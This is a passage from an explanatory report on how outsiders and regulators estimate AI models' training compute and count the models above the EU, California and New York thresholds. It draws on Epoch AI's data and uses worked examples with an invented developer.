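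The Commission's estimate of 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP for a language model with one billion parameters is harder to believe. It is based on 370,000 H100-hours and the same 50 percent utilization. By the short formula, a model of that size would need about 108 trillion tokens to reach that figure, three times as many as any other model on the Commission's list. The Commission doesn't name the model, but the description would fit Meta's Llama 3.2 1B. *UberWeb* calculates 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP for that model from nine trillion tokens, which is a twelfth of the Commission's figure and below 10^23. If the two are the same model, either the chips were far less busy than the Commission assumed or many of the hours went to something other than updating the model. A developer that has the inputs for both methods should therefore try both.

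### From test scores

Epoch AI estimates a model's undisclosed training compute from its scores on benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare their models. It collects scores for models whose training compute is known and, for each benchmark, fits a curve of score against compute. The curve is a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve. Scores start little better than guessing, rise quickly as compute increases, and level off near full marks. Epoch AI then reads off the compute at which the curve matches the model's score. It repeats this for every available benchmark and takes the median, so that one unusual score has little influence.

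To test the method, Epoch AI removed a model with known compute, fitted the curves to the remaining models and estimated the removed model's compute. It also did this with the whole Llama 3 family at once. The last column below is the larger of the known and estimated figures divided by the smaller.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 times too high |
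| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 1.5 times too low |
| Llama 3 8B (family left out) | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 2.1 times too low |
| Llama 3 70B (family left out) | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 times too high |
| Llama 3 405B (family left out) | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 times too high |

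The method's estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.0. It can tell a model trained with 10^23 FLOP from one trained with 10^25, but it is unreliable near a threshold. Two of the models, Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, were trained with between 6 and 8 × 10^24 FLOP, but the method put both above 10^25. If the error can be as large as a factor of five, an estimate of 2 × 10^25 could mean the true figure is anywhere from 4 × 10^24 to 10^26.

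The test may also overstate the method's accuracy, because it could only include models whose developers (DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta) had disclosed enough to calculate the true figure. Epoch AI uses the method on models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose data and training techniques may differ in ways outsiders cannot check.

Improvements in algorithms push the estimates upwards. A curve fitted to models from 2024 gives the compute needed to reach a given score with 2024 techniques. If a later developer needs only a third as much, a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP will look like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Restricting the curves to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family reduced this bias, but Epoch AI still declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro from its scores, because Google had released it later than the other models and the estimate would probably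 have been too high.

Reasoning models cause a more basic problem because they use extra compute at inference. Estimates based on the curves for ordinary models would wrongly count it as training compute. The same model can also score differently depending on how long its user lets it work, although its training compute does not change. Epoch AI therefore gives no figure for OpenAI's o1 and o3. It argues only that each was probably built on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o, by a company with enough chips for a run of more than 10^25 FLOP.

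Video generators lack standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compares them by user preference. Meta reported training Movie Gen with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Users preferred the videos from OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2, and both companies had more computing power available, so Epoch AI places the two models above 10^25 FLOP without giving a specific estimate for either.

Compute estimates based on test scores also cannot show whether compute is a good proxy for capability, because making them requires assuming that it is. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude them from any analysis of how compute and benchmark scores are related. A regulator that used such estimates to classify a model would in effect be applying a capability test, and could more simply use the scores themselves.

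### What outsiders can still estimate in 2026

Missing information was already a problem in April 2024. By then, Rahman and colleagues had found 81 models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and another 86 that might have exceeded that threshold but whose developers had not disclosed enough to confirm it. They called on developers to report their compute.

By mid-2025 the gap was clearest among the largest models. Epoch AI then listed 33 models as probably above 10^25 FLOP. It rated its estimates as high-precision for nine of them, none from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. It rated another ten as "speculative", and eight of those had no figure. In Epoch AI's general database, a speculative value may be too high or too low by a factor of about 30. The estimates below are for some of the more recent closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private.

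| Closed model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.8 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.4 × 10^25 | Remarks about cost |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Test scores |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Comparison with earlier Claude models |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Above 10^25, no figure | Likely underlying model and available chips |

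Epoch AI considers values from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP plausible for Claude Opus 4's training compute, so it is unclear from the estimate whether the model exceeded 10^26 FLOP.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, shows that a model's name is an unreliable guide to its training compute. According to Transformer, each earlier GPT generation had been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and the same step would have taken GPT-5 to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* argues that GPT-5's final training run took less compute than its predecessor's, because OpenAI was under market pressure and chose not to spend the time and compute on scaling it up further. Epoch AI thinks that GPT-5's whole development, including experiments, probably took more compute than GPT-4.5's.

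The training compute of open models is still easy to estimate in 2026, because anyone can count the parameters of a downloadable model and many developers state the number of training tokens. The usual substitute for these figures in closed models has become weaker, because leading models now commonly reason at length before answering, and the models with known compute that Epoch AI used for its curves date from 2024 or earlier.

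Researchers can still estimate a company's total computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents such estimates for five leading developers, covering research, training and inference together. These estimates give an upper limit on the compute a company could have used to train one model, but the limit is often too high to be useful. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A company with several times as many chips could have trained a model above 10^26, or it could have used them to run experiments and answer its customers' questions.

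## Deciding what counts as one model

Suppose Larch, an invented developer, uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for one large training run and builds five products from the result. A researcher counting models above 10^25 FLOP could correctly report any number from one to five for Larch, depending on the counting rules. The researcher has to fix those rules before starting, because otherwise two people can count the same products, get different totals, and have no way to tell who is right.

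The word "model" does not settle what counts as one model. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) searched academic papers and more than 80 policy documents and found 83 definitions of an AI system but only 43 of an AI model. They propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture. Taken literally, this would make every update a new model, because further training changes the parameters. The European Commission's guidelines come close to the opposite view, that an updated model is still the same model.

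### Which compute to add up

The AI Act applies a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to a model's cumulative training compute. In Annex A.1 of its guidelines, the European Commission tells developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and gives examples.

| Use of compute | Counts towards 10^25 in the EU? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training and fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including data later thrown away | Yes |
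| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the models that a developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Training a teacher model | No |
| Training a separate model that scores answers | No |
| Exploratory research and failed experiments | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the training compute includes the compute used to generate all 100, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10.

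Annex A.1 does not name reinforcement learning, but the general rule covers it. The model's attempts are private data from which it learns, so the compute used to generate them should count along with the compute used to adjust the parameters. Counting synthetic data and reinforcement learning can put a model above the threshold. For example, a developer might use 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training, 10^24 for private synthetic data and 1.5 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. The same model would be below it under Heim and Koessler's proposal to count only pre-training.

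Merging combines the parameters of several trained models, for example by averaging them. If two models were trained separately with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the merged model would have a total training compute of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, although neither original was above 10^25.

The Commission doesn't count the compute used in failed experiments, because they contribute only through what people learn from them. An abandoned training run seems to fall into this category, but if the developer reuses its parameters in the next attempt, the compute used to train them counts.

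The hardest choice is how to count distillation. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the output of a "teacher", usually a larger model. Suppose the teacher took 10^26 FLOP to train and the student takes 6 × 10^24, including the compute the teacher used to produce the training material. The Commission leaves out the teacher's own training, so the student stays below the 10^25 threshold. Including it would put even a tiny student above the threshold, and would count the same training again for every student. But leaving it out means a distilled model can be much more capable than its compute total suggests.

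New York's RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, by contrast also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. At the chip prices and speeds used above for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $5 million buys between 2 × 10^24 and 9 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth of the Act's main threshold of 10^26. An amendment published by the New York State Senate has since replaced that article of the law, so the clause should be read as an example of a different rule rather than as current law.

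According to Secure Privacy's *California SB 53 Frontier AI Transparency Act Explained*, California's SB 53 counts compute from the initial training run plus any later fine-tuning or "material modification". Reinforcement learning fits this description, but generating synthetic data fits it less clearly, so the same model may have a higher compute total under EU rules than under California's.

Even within the EU, a model's compute total depends on what the total is used for. For a model without systemic risk, the Commission counts only compute that contributes directly to parameter updates. Generating private synthetic data therefore counts towards the 10^25 threshold but not the 10^23 threshold.

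### A developer's own versions

Most AI products are derivatives, which developers make by training an existing base model further. The Commission treats everything from the large pre-training run that builds a model's general capabilities through fine-tuning, release and later updates as part of the same model's "lifecycle". Under this rule, Larch's five products are one model. Larch must track the total training compute for as long as it continues training, so a model can also cross the threshold after its release.

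The AI Office's draft of April 2025 would have produced far higher counts. The Future of Life Institute's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a developer's own modification would have created a distinct model if it used more than a third of 10^22 FLOP, the level then proposed for general-purpose models. That threshold is about 3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.03 percent of 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning usually takes about 1 percent of pre-training compute, so nearly every update to a frontier model would have counted as a new model. The July guidelines dropped this test for a developer's own work.

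The guidelines do not say how to total compute under the lifecycle rule when a developer builds several versions in parallel from one base model. Suppose Larch's base run had taken only 9 × 10^24 FLOP and Larch had then used 5 × 10^23 FLOP to build each of three versions. Each version would have a total of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, but all the training together would come to 1.05 × 10^25. Since the three versions are legally one model, Larch might have to report the larger figure. The smaller figure seems more sensible because no single version benefits from all of that training.

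### Versions made by other companies

Many companies download an open model and train it further. Under the AI Act, a model's "provider" is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. The Commission considers a company the provider of the model it has modified if the further training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original was a systemic-risk model, the modified one is presumed to be one too, and the count rises by one.

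The table applies the rule to Meta's Llama 3 family. The last column gives the limit that would apply if the modifier did not know the original compute and could not estimate it.

| Original model | Original compute (FLOP) | One third | Limit if the original figure is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.1 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |
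| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |

To meet the test, a modifier of the 405B model would need to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is itself above the systemic-risk threshold. That is equivalent to training on more than 5.2 trillion further tokens, a third of the 15.6 trillion Meta originally used. Typical fine-tuning, at 1 percent of the original compute, uses about 1/33 of the required amount. The Commission expects few modifications to meet the test at present and calls it "primarily forward-looking".

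The draft had set fixed compute limits for modifiers, at a third of 10^22 or of 10^25, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. The Commission switched to a fraction of the original model's compute because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. Under a fixed limit, the same modification could exceed the limit for a large model but not for a small one.

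Fixed limits still apply when a modifier doesn't know the original model's training compute. They are now a third of 10^25 for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 for others. These are nearly always stricter than limits based on the original's compute, because most original models are well above the relevant threshold. For a model like Llama 3 70B, the fixed limit would be more than 60 times lower. Meta publishes its figures, so this affects models whose developers disclose less. Companies usually fine-tune closed models through the developer's own service, and then it may not be clear who the modifier is. The Commission suggests looking at who controls the parameters.

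The one-third rule also leaves a small gap. A company could take a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and add 2.5 × 10^24, for a total of 1.05 × 10^25. The addition is only 31 percent of the original, so the company does not become a provider, and the original developer's model is still below the threshold. Nobody has to file a notification for the modified model, even though it is above 10^25. The gap exists for any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April draft had closed it by also making a modifier the provider whenever the combined total passed 10^25.

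American legislators have dealt with modified models less precisely. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used more than a certain amount of compute. In the version that a California State Assembly committee analysed, a new state agency would have set that amount from 2027. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a report for each new frontier model and for any "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Out of Control's *More on SB 53* objects that the law is unclear about what happens when an unaffiliated company modifies the model.

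### Models the public cannot use

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models on the EU market and exempts those used only for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission also counts a model as on the market if a company uses it only internally but that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. According to ML Strategies, New York's law goes further and, like California's, covers frontier models that a company uses only internally.

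Regulators may also learn of a model long before the public does. The duty to notify the Commission can begin before the large pre-training run, because the Commission expects developers to have estimated their cumulative compute by then. A regulator's register could therefore include models that have not been trained yet.

Outside researchers can count only models they have heard of. Epoch AI acknowledges that its data lag behind training and omit any model that a developer never reveals. It thinks the largest models of their time are likely to become public. If a company kept its largest model for its own research, that assumption would be wrong and outsiders would not know. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP can include a model as soon as it is announced, and it included Llama 4 Behemoth while Meta was still training it.

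### One base run, five products

Larch's five products all build on the base run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so each is above 10^25 FLOP if that compute counts toward its total.

| Product | Made from | Extra training (FLOP) | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larch Chat | Base model | 2 × 10^23 | Public |
| Larch Fast | Larch Chat, stored in less precise numbers | None | Public |
| Larch Code | Base model | 5 × 10^23 | Public |
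| Larch Reason | Base model | 8 × 10^24 | Public |
| Larch Lab | Larch Reason | 10^24 | Larch's own researchers |

| Counting rule | Count | Why |
|---|---|---|
| One model per base run | 1 | All five share a base run |
| A new model when extra training exceeds a third of the original compute | 2 | Only Reason qualifies; Lab belongs with it |
| A new model after any further training, public models only | 3 | Chat, Code and Reason; Fast had no further training |
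| Every public product | 4 | All except Lab |
| Every product | 5 | All |

The Commission would count one model for Larch, because its one-third test applies only to other companies. If an outside company had carried out the 8 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning, the Commission would count Reason as a second model, with that company as its provider.

Epoch AI has used different rules for different purposes. Its forecast counts one model per distinct training run. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 therefore count as one model, because DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3. Epoch AI chose this rule to avoid tracking many variants, though it concedes that some may be significant in their own right.

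Epoch AI states a similar rule for its list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and leaves out variants of Llama 3.1 405B. But the list has separate entries for GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Epoch AI's reasoning about o1 and o3 is consistent with OpenAI having built both on GPT-4o itself. If OpenAI did, the three entries should be one, and the list would shrink from 33 models to 31.

The inconsistency is hard to avoid, because nobody can count two products as one model without knowing whether they share a base model. Counting by base run fits the EU's rules better, but outsiders can do it reliably only where developers explain how they made their models. Counting product names is easy to check but depends on marketing, since a company can raise its count by giving an update a new name. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025),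 the criteria for definitions in California's SB 53 include the "external verifiability" of whether a model is covered.

### Models and developers

Larch is one developer under every rule in the table, so a count of developers is much less sensitive than a count of models to how one treats derivatives. It is also less sensitive to errors in compute estimates, because a company with several models above a threshold stays in the count even if one estimate is wrong. Epoch AI's 33 models came from 12 developers, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of them. The Future of Life Institute had cited an estimate of 11 providers in April 2025.

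The definition of a developer still matters. In the EU, a company that has a contractor build a model and then markets it under its own name is the provider, even though it trained nothing. Under SB 53, a frontier developer is one that has trained a frontier model or started to train one. New York's amended law refers to a person who "has trained" one, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. California also has a narrower category of large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A small company that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP would therefore count as a frontier developer but not as a large one.

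A regulator planning its work needs to count both models and developers. EU providers, for example, must document each model separately but can use a single copyright policy for all of them. Anyone checking an old prediction also needs to count whichever of the two it was about. Clark warned that the EU would regulate far more companies than it expected, so a rise in the number of models alone would not prove him right.

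## How many models have crossed 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

The last full count of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33. It estimated that Grok-3 and, with much less certainty, Claude Opus 4 were also above 10^26. It has since put Grok 4 above 10^26 as well. The true totals in autumn 2026 must be higher, but the leading developers disclose too little for outsiders to say how much higher.

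### Counts from 2023 to 2026

Every count in the table comes from Epoch AI, but its researchers did not include the same models each time. The October 2024 figures come from *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024), an earlier version of its database.

| Date | Above 10^23 | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Counting rule | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | – | 1 (GPT-4) | 0 | First known model at this level | Epoch AI, database page |
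| March 2024 | 81, and 86 more possible | A few | 0 | Models with enough published detail for an estimate | Rahman and colleagues |
| October 2024 | 127, and 94 more likely | A few | 0 | The same, with unconfirmed models counted separately | Epoch AI, large-scale list |
| May 2025 | At least 324 | – | At least 1 (Grok-3) | All known models likely to be above the level, notable or not | Epoch AI, forecast |
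| Mid-2025 | – | 33, and 22 more possible | 2, one of them speculative | Announced models, mostly without variants of the same base model | Epoch AI, 10^25 list |
| September 2026 | No total | No total | No total; Grok 4 is the largest known run | – | Epoch AI, summary of findings |

The jump from "a few" models above 10^25 FLOP to 33 in about eight months is misleading. Epoch AI later found that developers had announced roughly two such models a month during 2024, which would make about twenty by October. Most of the 33 were therefore already public when Epoch AI wrote "a few", but it had not yet estimated their compute. In April 2024, Rahman and colleagues had left Claude 3 and Sora out of their main count even at 10^23 FLOP, because Anthropic and OpenAI had published so little about them. Claude 3 Opus and Sora are now both on the 10^25 list.

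To estimate a growth rate, it is better to sort one list by release date than to compare snapshots, because differences between snapshots reflect both growth in the number of models and improvements in Epoch AI's knowledge of them.

Known models accumulated more slowly above 10^23 FLOP than above 10^25. The first two above 10^23 were AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, Go-playing models that DeepMind published in 2017. No language model reached that level until 2020. Epoch AI knew of 32 models above 10^23 by 2022, about five years after the first two. The list of models above 10^25 reached 33 little more than two years after GPT-4.

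Some of the older figures contradict each other. For 2020, Rahman and colleagues give 11 models above 10^23 FLOP in their report's summary but two in its body, while the October 2024 page gives five. That page also says 221 models have "known compute", but 221 is the sum of its 127 known and 94 unconfirmed models. The 127 figure is safer to compare with the March 2024 figure of 81.

### How Epoch AI searched

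Epoch AI had to search for models above 10^25 FLOP because no register lists them. Its researchers started with the companies they knew had enough chips to train one: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. They reviewed all recent releases from these companies and looked more briefly at other developers in their database.

To find models from lesser-known developers, the researchers searched public leaderboards, including results on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GPQA, a set of hard science questions, as well as Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two models and pick the better one. A model was a candidate if it matched or beat the lowest score among three models they knew to be above 10^25 FLOP (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). They also looked at the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open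 models.

The researchers had to search separately for models from Chinese developers. They checked two China-focused rankings, CompassRank and CompassArena, for models that outscored ones known to be just under 10^25 FLOP, such as Yi Lightning and Llama 3 70B. They then estimated each candidate's training compute.

This method is good at finding capable models from well-known companies. It could miss a model whose developer used 10^25 FLOP inefficiently, because the model might score below the bar, or a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The bar also becomes less selective every year, because better algorithms let developers match the original GPT-4 with far less compute. The researchers then have more candidates to rule out, and a smaller share turn out to be above 10^25 FLOP.

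The search also covered models that do not mainly handle text. Image generators have no standard tests, so the researchers compared them with Stable Diffusion 3, whose developer had reported training it with less than 10^23 FLOP. They found no image generators they believed were above 10^25 FLOP. Recraft V3, which was near the top of the image generator rankings in mid-2025, came from a company that probably could not have afforded such a run. The researchers also found no audio, biology or game-playing models at this scale. Of the 33 models on the list, 30 are language models, many of which also accept images, and the other three generate video.

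At 10^23 FLOP, where far more organisations can afford a training run, Rahman and colleagues had to search more widely. They examined models with at least a billion parameters on Papers With Code, a site that linked research papers to their software, and did the same on Hugging Face for models with more than 100 downloads. They also ran web searches in 15 languages besides English. For the Chinese searches, they translated phrases such as "trillion parameter" and "large AI model", entered them in the search engine Baidu, and followed up every model named in the first hundred results. These searches were among the most productive and turned up many large models the researchers had never heard of. Searches of the academic literature added no models to those found in other ways.

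Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that commercial software is hard to cover because a company may advertise an AI assistant without saying whether it trained the model itself or pays to use someone else's. Their example is Salesforce's EinsteinGPT, which might have used an OpenAI model or one of Salesforce's own. They also could not tell how many large models developers had kept secret.

### The 33 models of mid-2025

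The table sorts Epoch AI's list by developer and by how much confidence Epoch AI has in each estimate.

| Developer | Country | High-precision | Low-precision | Speculative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Google | United States | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Anthropic | United States | 0 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | United States | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
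| Inflection AI | United States | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Zhipu | China | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | France | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| NVIDIA | United States | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | | **9** | **14** | **10** | **33** |

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP depends heavily on how much evidence is required. Counting only high-precision estimates gives 9, adding low-precision ones gives 23, and adding speculative ones gives 33. Epoch AI believes another 22 models are below 10^25 but cannot confidently rule them out, and including them all would give 55. For a regulator deciding how many staff to hire, 33 is a reasonable central figure. A regulator that had to prove each case from public information could do so for only a few models beyond the first 9.

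For six of the nine high-precision models, Epoch AI estimated compute by multiplying parameters by training data. Inflection AI itself reported the compute for Inflection-2. The estimates for xAI's two models, Grok-2 and Grok-3, are the weakest of the group because they are based on the length of the training run, the available chips and public statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

Seven of the 14 low-precision estimates are based only on test scores. The estimates for Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Mistral Large 2 combine test scores with information about hardware. The other five rely on limited information, such as what Mistral Large cost to train.

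All ten speculative entries belong to OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. For eight of them, Epoch AI inferred the compute from the model's performance and the company's supply of chips. This method is plausible for a company like Google, but it favours rich companies. The video generators Kling and Seedance also perform well, yet Epoch AI put them among the 22 models it could not rule out, partly because it thought their developers had fewer chips.

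The 25 models with a numerical estimate are concentrated near the bottom of the range:

| Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Models |
|---|---|
| 1.0 to 1.9 × 10^25 | 9 |
| 2.0 to 3.9 × 10^25 | 10 |
| 4.0 to 9.9 × 10^25 | 4 |
| 10^26 and above | 2 |

Doubling the threshold to 2 × 10^25 would have removed nine of these 25 models, and doubling it again would have removed ten more. Because so many models are this close to the threshold, fairly small errors in the compute estimates can also change the count.

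### Countries

American companies trained 26 of the 33 models, Chinese companies four, Mistral two and Aramco, the Saudi oil company, one. The United States accounts for 79 percent of these models, compared with 53 percent (43 of 81) of the models above 10^23 FLOP in March 2024. China accounts for 12 percent, compared with 23 percent (19 of 81). The two lists are more than a year apart, but a similar difference would be likely at any one date, because few companies outside the United States could afford the largest training runs.

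At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, developers are spread across many more countries. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country* (2025), which uses Epoch AI's data, included 20 countries and territories by August 2026, among them Bulgaria, Finland and Ukraine.

Counts by country depend on how one classifies international companies. The table above treats Google as American, but its AI division, Google DeepMind, has its headquarters in London. Rahman and colleagues classed models from the merged division as multinational. Under that rule, the number of American models above 10^25 FLOP would fall from 26 to 20.

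The rule makes an even larger difference for the United Kingdom. Epoch AI credited it with six models above 10^23 FLOP in October 2024 and 41 by September 2025. It seems more likely that Epoch AI began to count Google DeepMind's models, or others with authors in several countries, towards the British total than that British developers trained 35 large models in eleven months. Our World in Data counts a model once for every country where its developers are based, so adding up its national totals would count some models more than once.

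Models trained with more compute were also less likely to be open. In March 2024 anyone could download 38 of the 81 models above 10^23 FLOP, but most of those 38 had used less than 10^24. The largest of them, Falcon-180B, had used 3.8 × 10^24, about a fifth of GPT-4's estimated total. Four months later Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, a downloadable model that had used ten times as much compute as Falcon-180B and so passed 10^25. Closed models from three companies still make up most of the 10^25 list.

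### The first models above 10^26

In May 2025, Epoch AI identified Grok-3, which xAI had released that February, as the first model in its data trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI considers the most reliable entries in its database accurate to within a factor of three. Even if the lower of its two estimates for Grok-3, 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, were three times too high, the model would have used about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is still above 10^26.

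Grok 4 followed in July. Epoch AI estimated that its training took 246 million H100-hours, based on what Epoch knew about Grok-3's training and assumptions about how far xAI had scaled it up. The total of about 5 × 10^26 FLOP looks slightly high for that many hours. At 16-bit precision, the chips would have had to run at 57 percent of their peak speed to reach it. The typical range is 30 to 50 percent, which would give 2.6 to 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Some use of 8-bit numbers could explain the difference.

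Grok 4's training compute is above 10^26 FLOP if the chip-hours are roughly right. Utilisation would have to fall to 11 percent to bring it below that threshold. The chip-hours are the weaker part of the estimate because they depend on vague statements from xAI.

Some people have suggested that xAI completed a training run of 10^27 FLOP. Transformer calls this claim dubious and notes that other estimates are closer to 10^26.

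Epoch AI's case that Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 FLOP is indirect. It thinks Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet with between 1 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP and may have used more for Claude Sonnet 4. Opus 4 is the larger model of its generation, so it probably used more compute than Sonnet 4. Epoch AI adds that Opus 4's compute could be comparable to that of GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. But it estimates that one of those two models is above 10^26 FLOP and the other below, so the comparison does not show whether Opus 4 exceeded the threshold.

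GPT-4.5 might have used more than 10^26 FLOP in training. The estimate of 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP is based on its test scores, and if that estimate is too low by the method's average error, the true figure would be about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP.

The number of models above 10^26 FLOP by July 2025 also depends on the counting rule. If xAI made Grok 4 by training its Grok-3 further, a rule of one model per base run would count them as one. A strict count that uses this rule and excludes Claude Opus 4 would then be one model. A looser count that treats the two Grok models separately and includes Opus 4 would be three.

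### What is known about 2026

By autumn 2026, Epoch AI had not added to its page of 33 models. The page includes neither Grok 4 nor GPT-5, and it still describes Llama 4 Behemoth as being in training. Readers can easily mistake it for a current list because a line at the bottom gives the size of Epoch AI's database as over 3,700 models, several hundred more than in September 2025. The count of 33 is best cited as a mid-2025 figure.

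Grok 4 brings the known total to at least 34. If developers had kept announcing two models a month after June 2025, as they did in 2024, the total would have passed 60 by October 2026, but this is only an extrapolation.

In spring 2026, trade websites attributed conflicting model counts to Epoch AI, including 12 and "over 30". Neither of these figures is good evidence for a count in 2026. "Over 30" matches what Epoch AI wrote in June 2025. Twelve is the number of developers on Epoch AI's list, so whoever published that figure may have confused developers with models.

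Epoch AI's database is available as a file. DataHub, a website that republishes datasets, had a copy from March 2026 whose columns include "Estimated over 1e25 FLOP" and "Maybe over 1e25 FLOP". Readers can filter on these columns to update the counts of 33 and 22, as long as Epoch AI has kept the columns up to date.

DataHub's row counts can't be used to count models. It gives about 3,600 rows for models above 10^23 FLOP and about 21,600 for all models, but Epoch AI's whole database held only a little over 3,600 models in October 2026. DataHub probably counted lines of text, and the long notes on each model take up several lines.

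Epoch AI's "frontier models" are those that were among the largest in the world at their release, so they include old models that are tiny by current standards and can't substitute for the 10^25 list either. Epoch AI also narrowed the definition between September 2025 and October 2026, from the top ten models by training compute at release to the top five.

At 10^26, the best recent evidence is Epoch AI's September 2026 summary of findings, which still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Developers may still have scaled up after July 2025, since a company could have completed a larger run without disclosing its size.

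The leading companies have enough chips. According to the same summary, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At the speed Meta achieved with Llama 3.1, that many chips would perform 10^27 operations in about six weeks and 10^26 in about four days, so a company with a data centre like this could routinely do training runs of 10^26 FLOP.

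A company that has enough chips for a large run may still choose a smaller one. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. He thought that using half of them for three months to train one model would have been "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needed them for experiments and for answering users. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6, unlike GPT-5, to need more pre-training compute than GPT-4.5, but a model could use 50% more compute than GPT-4.5 and still be just below 10^26 FLOP.

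Recent models are more likely to have crossed 10^26 FLOP because developers continue training them after pre-training. Transformer reported in 2025 that the cost of this later training was becoming comparable to that of pre-training. A developer that uses 6 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and the same amount for reinforcement learning uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in total, which is above California's threshold. An outsider who estimated only the pre-training compute would put the model well below that threshold.

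Several developers therefore probably had models above 10^26 FLOP by autumn 2026, but it is quite possible that some of their best-known models were still below it. Public evidence does not settle the question for any particular model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic.

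## Models close to the 10^25 line and disputes over their classification

Six of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 have estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25. Any of them would be at or below the line if its true figure were 17 percent lower, which is within the error of up to 30 percent that the European Commission allows in developers' own estimates. Removing all six would leave 27 models and reduce the number of developers from 12 to nine, because Inflection AI, Huawei and Aramco have no other models on the list.

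Most of the calculations below come from *Compute-intensive models*, a public table with Epoch AI's working notes.

| Model | Developer | Estimate (FLOP) | Basis | At or below 10^25 if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection-2 | Inflection AI | 1.0 × 10^25 | Company's own round number | The company rounded up |
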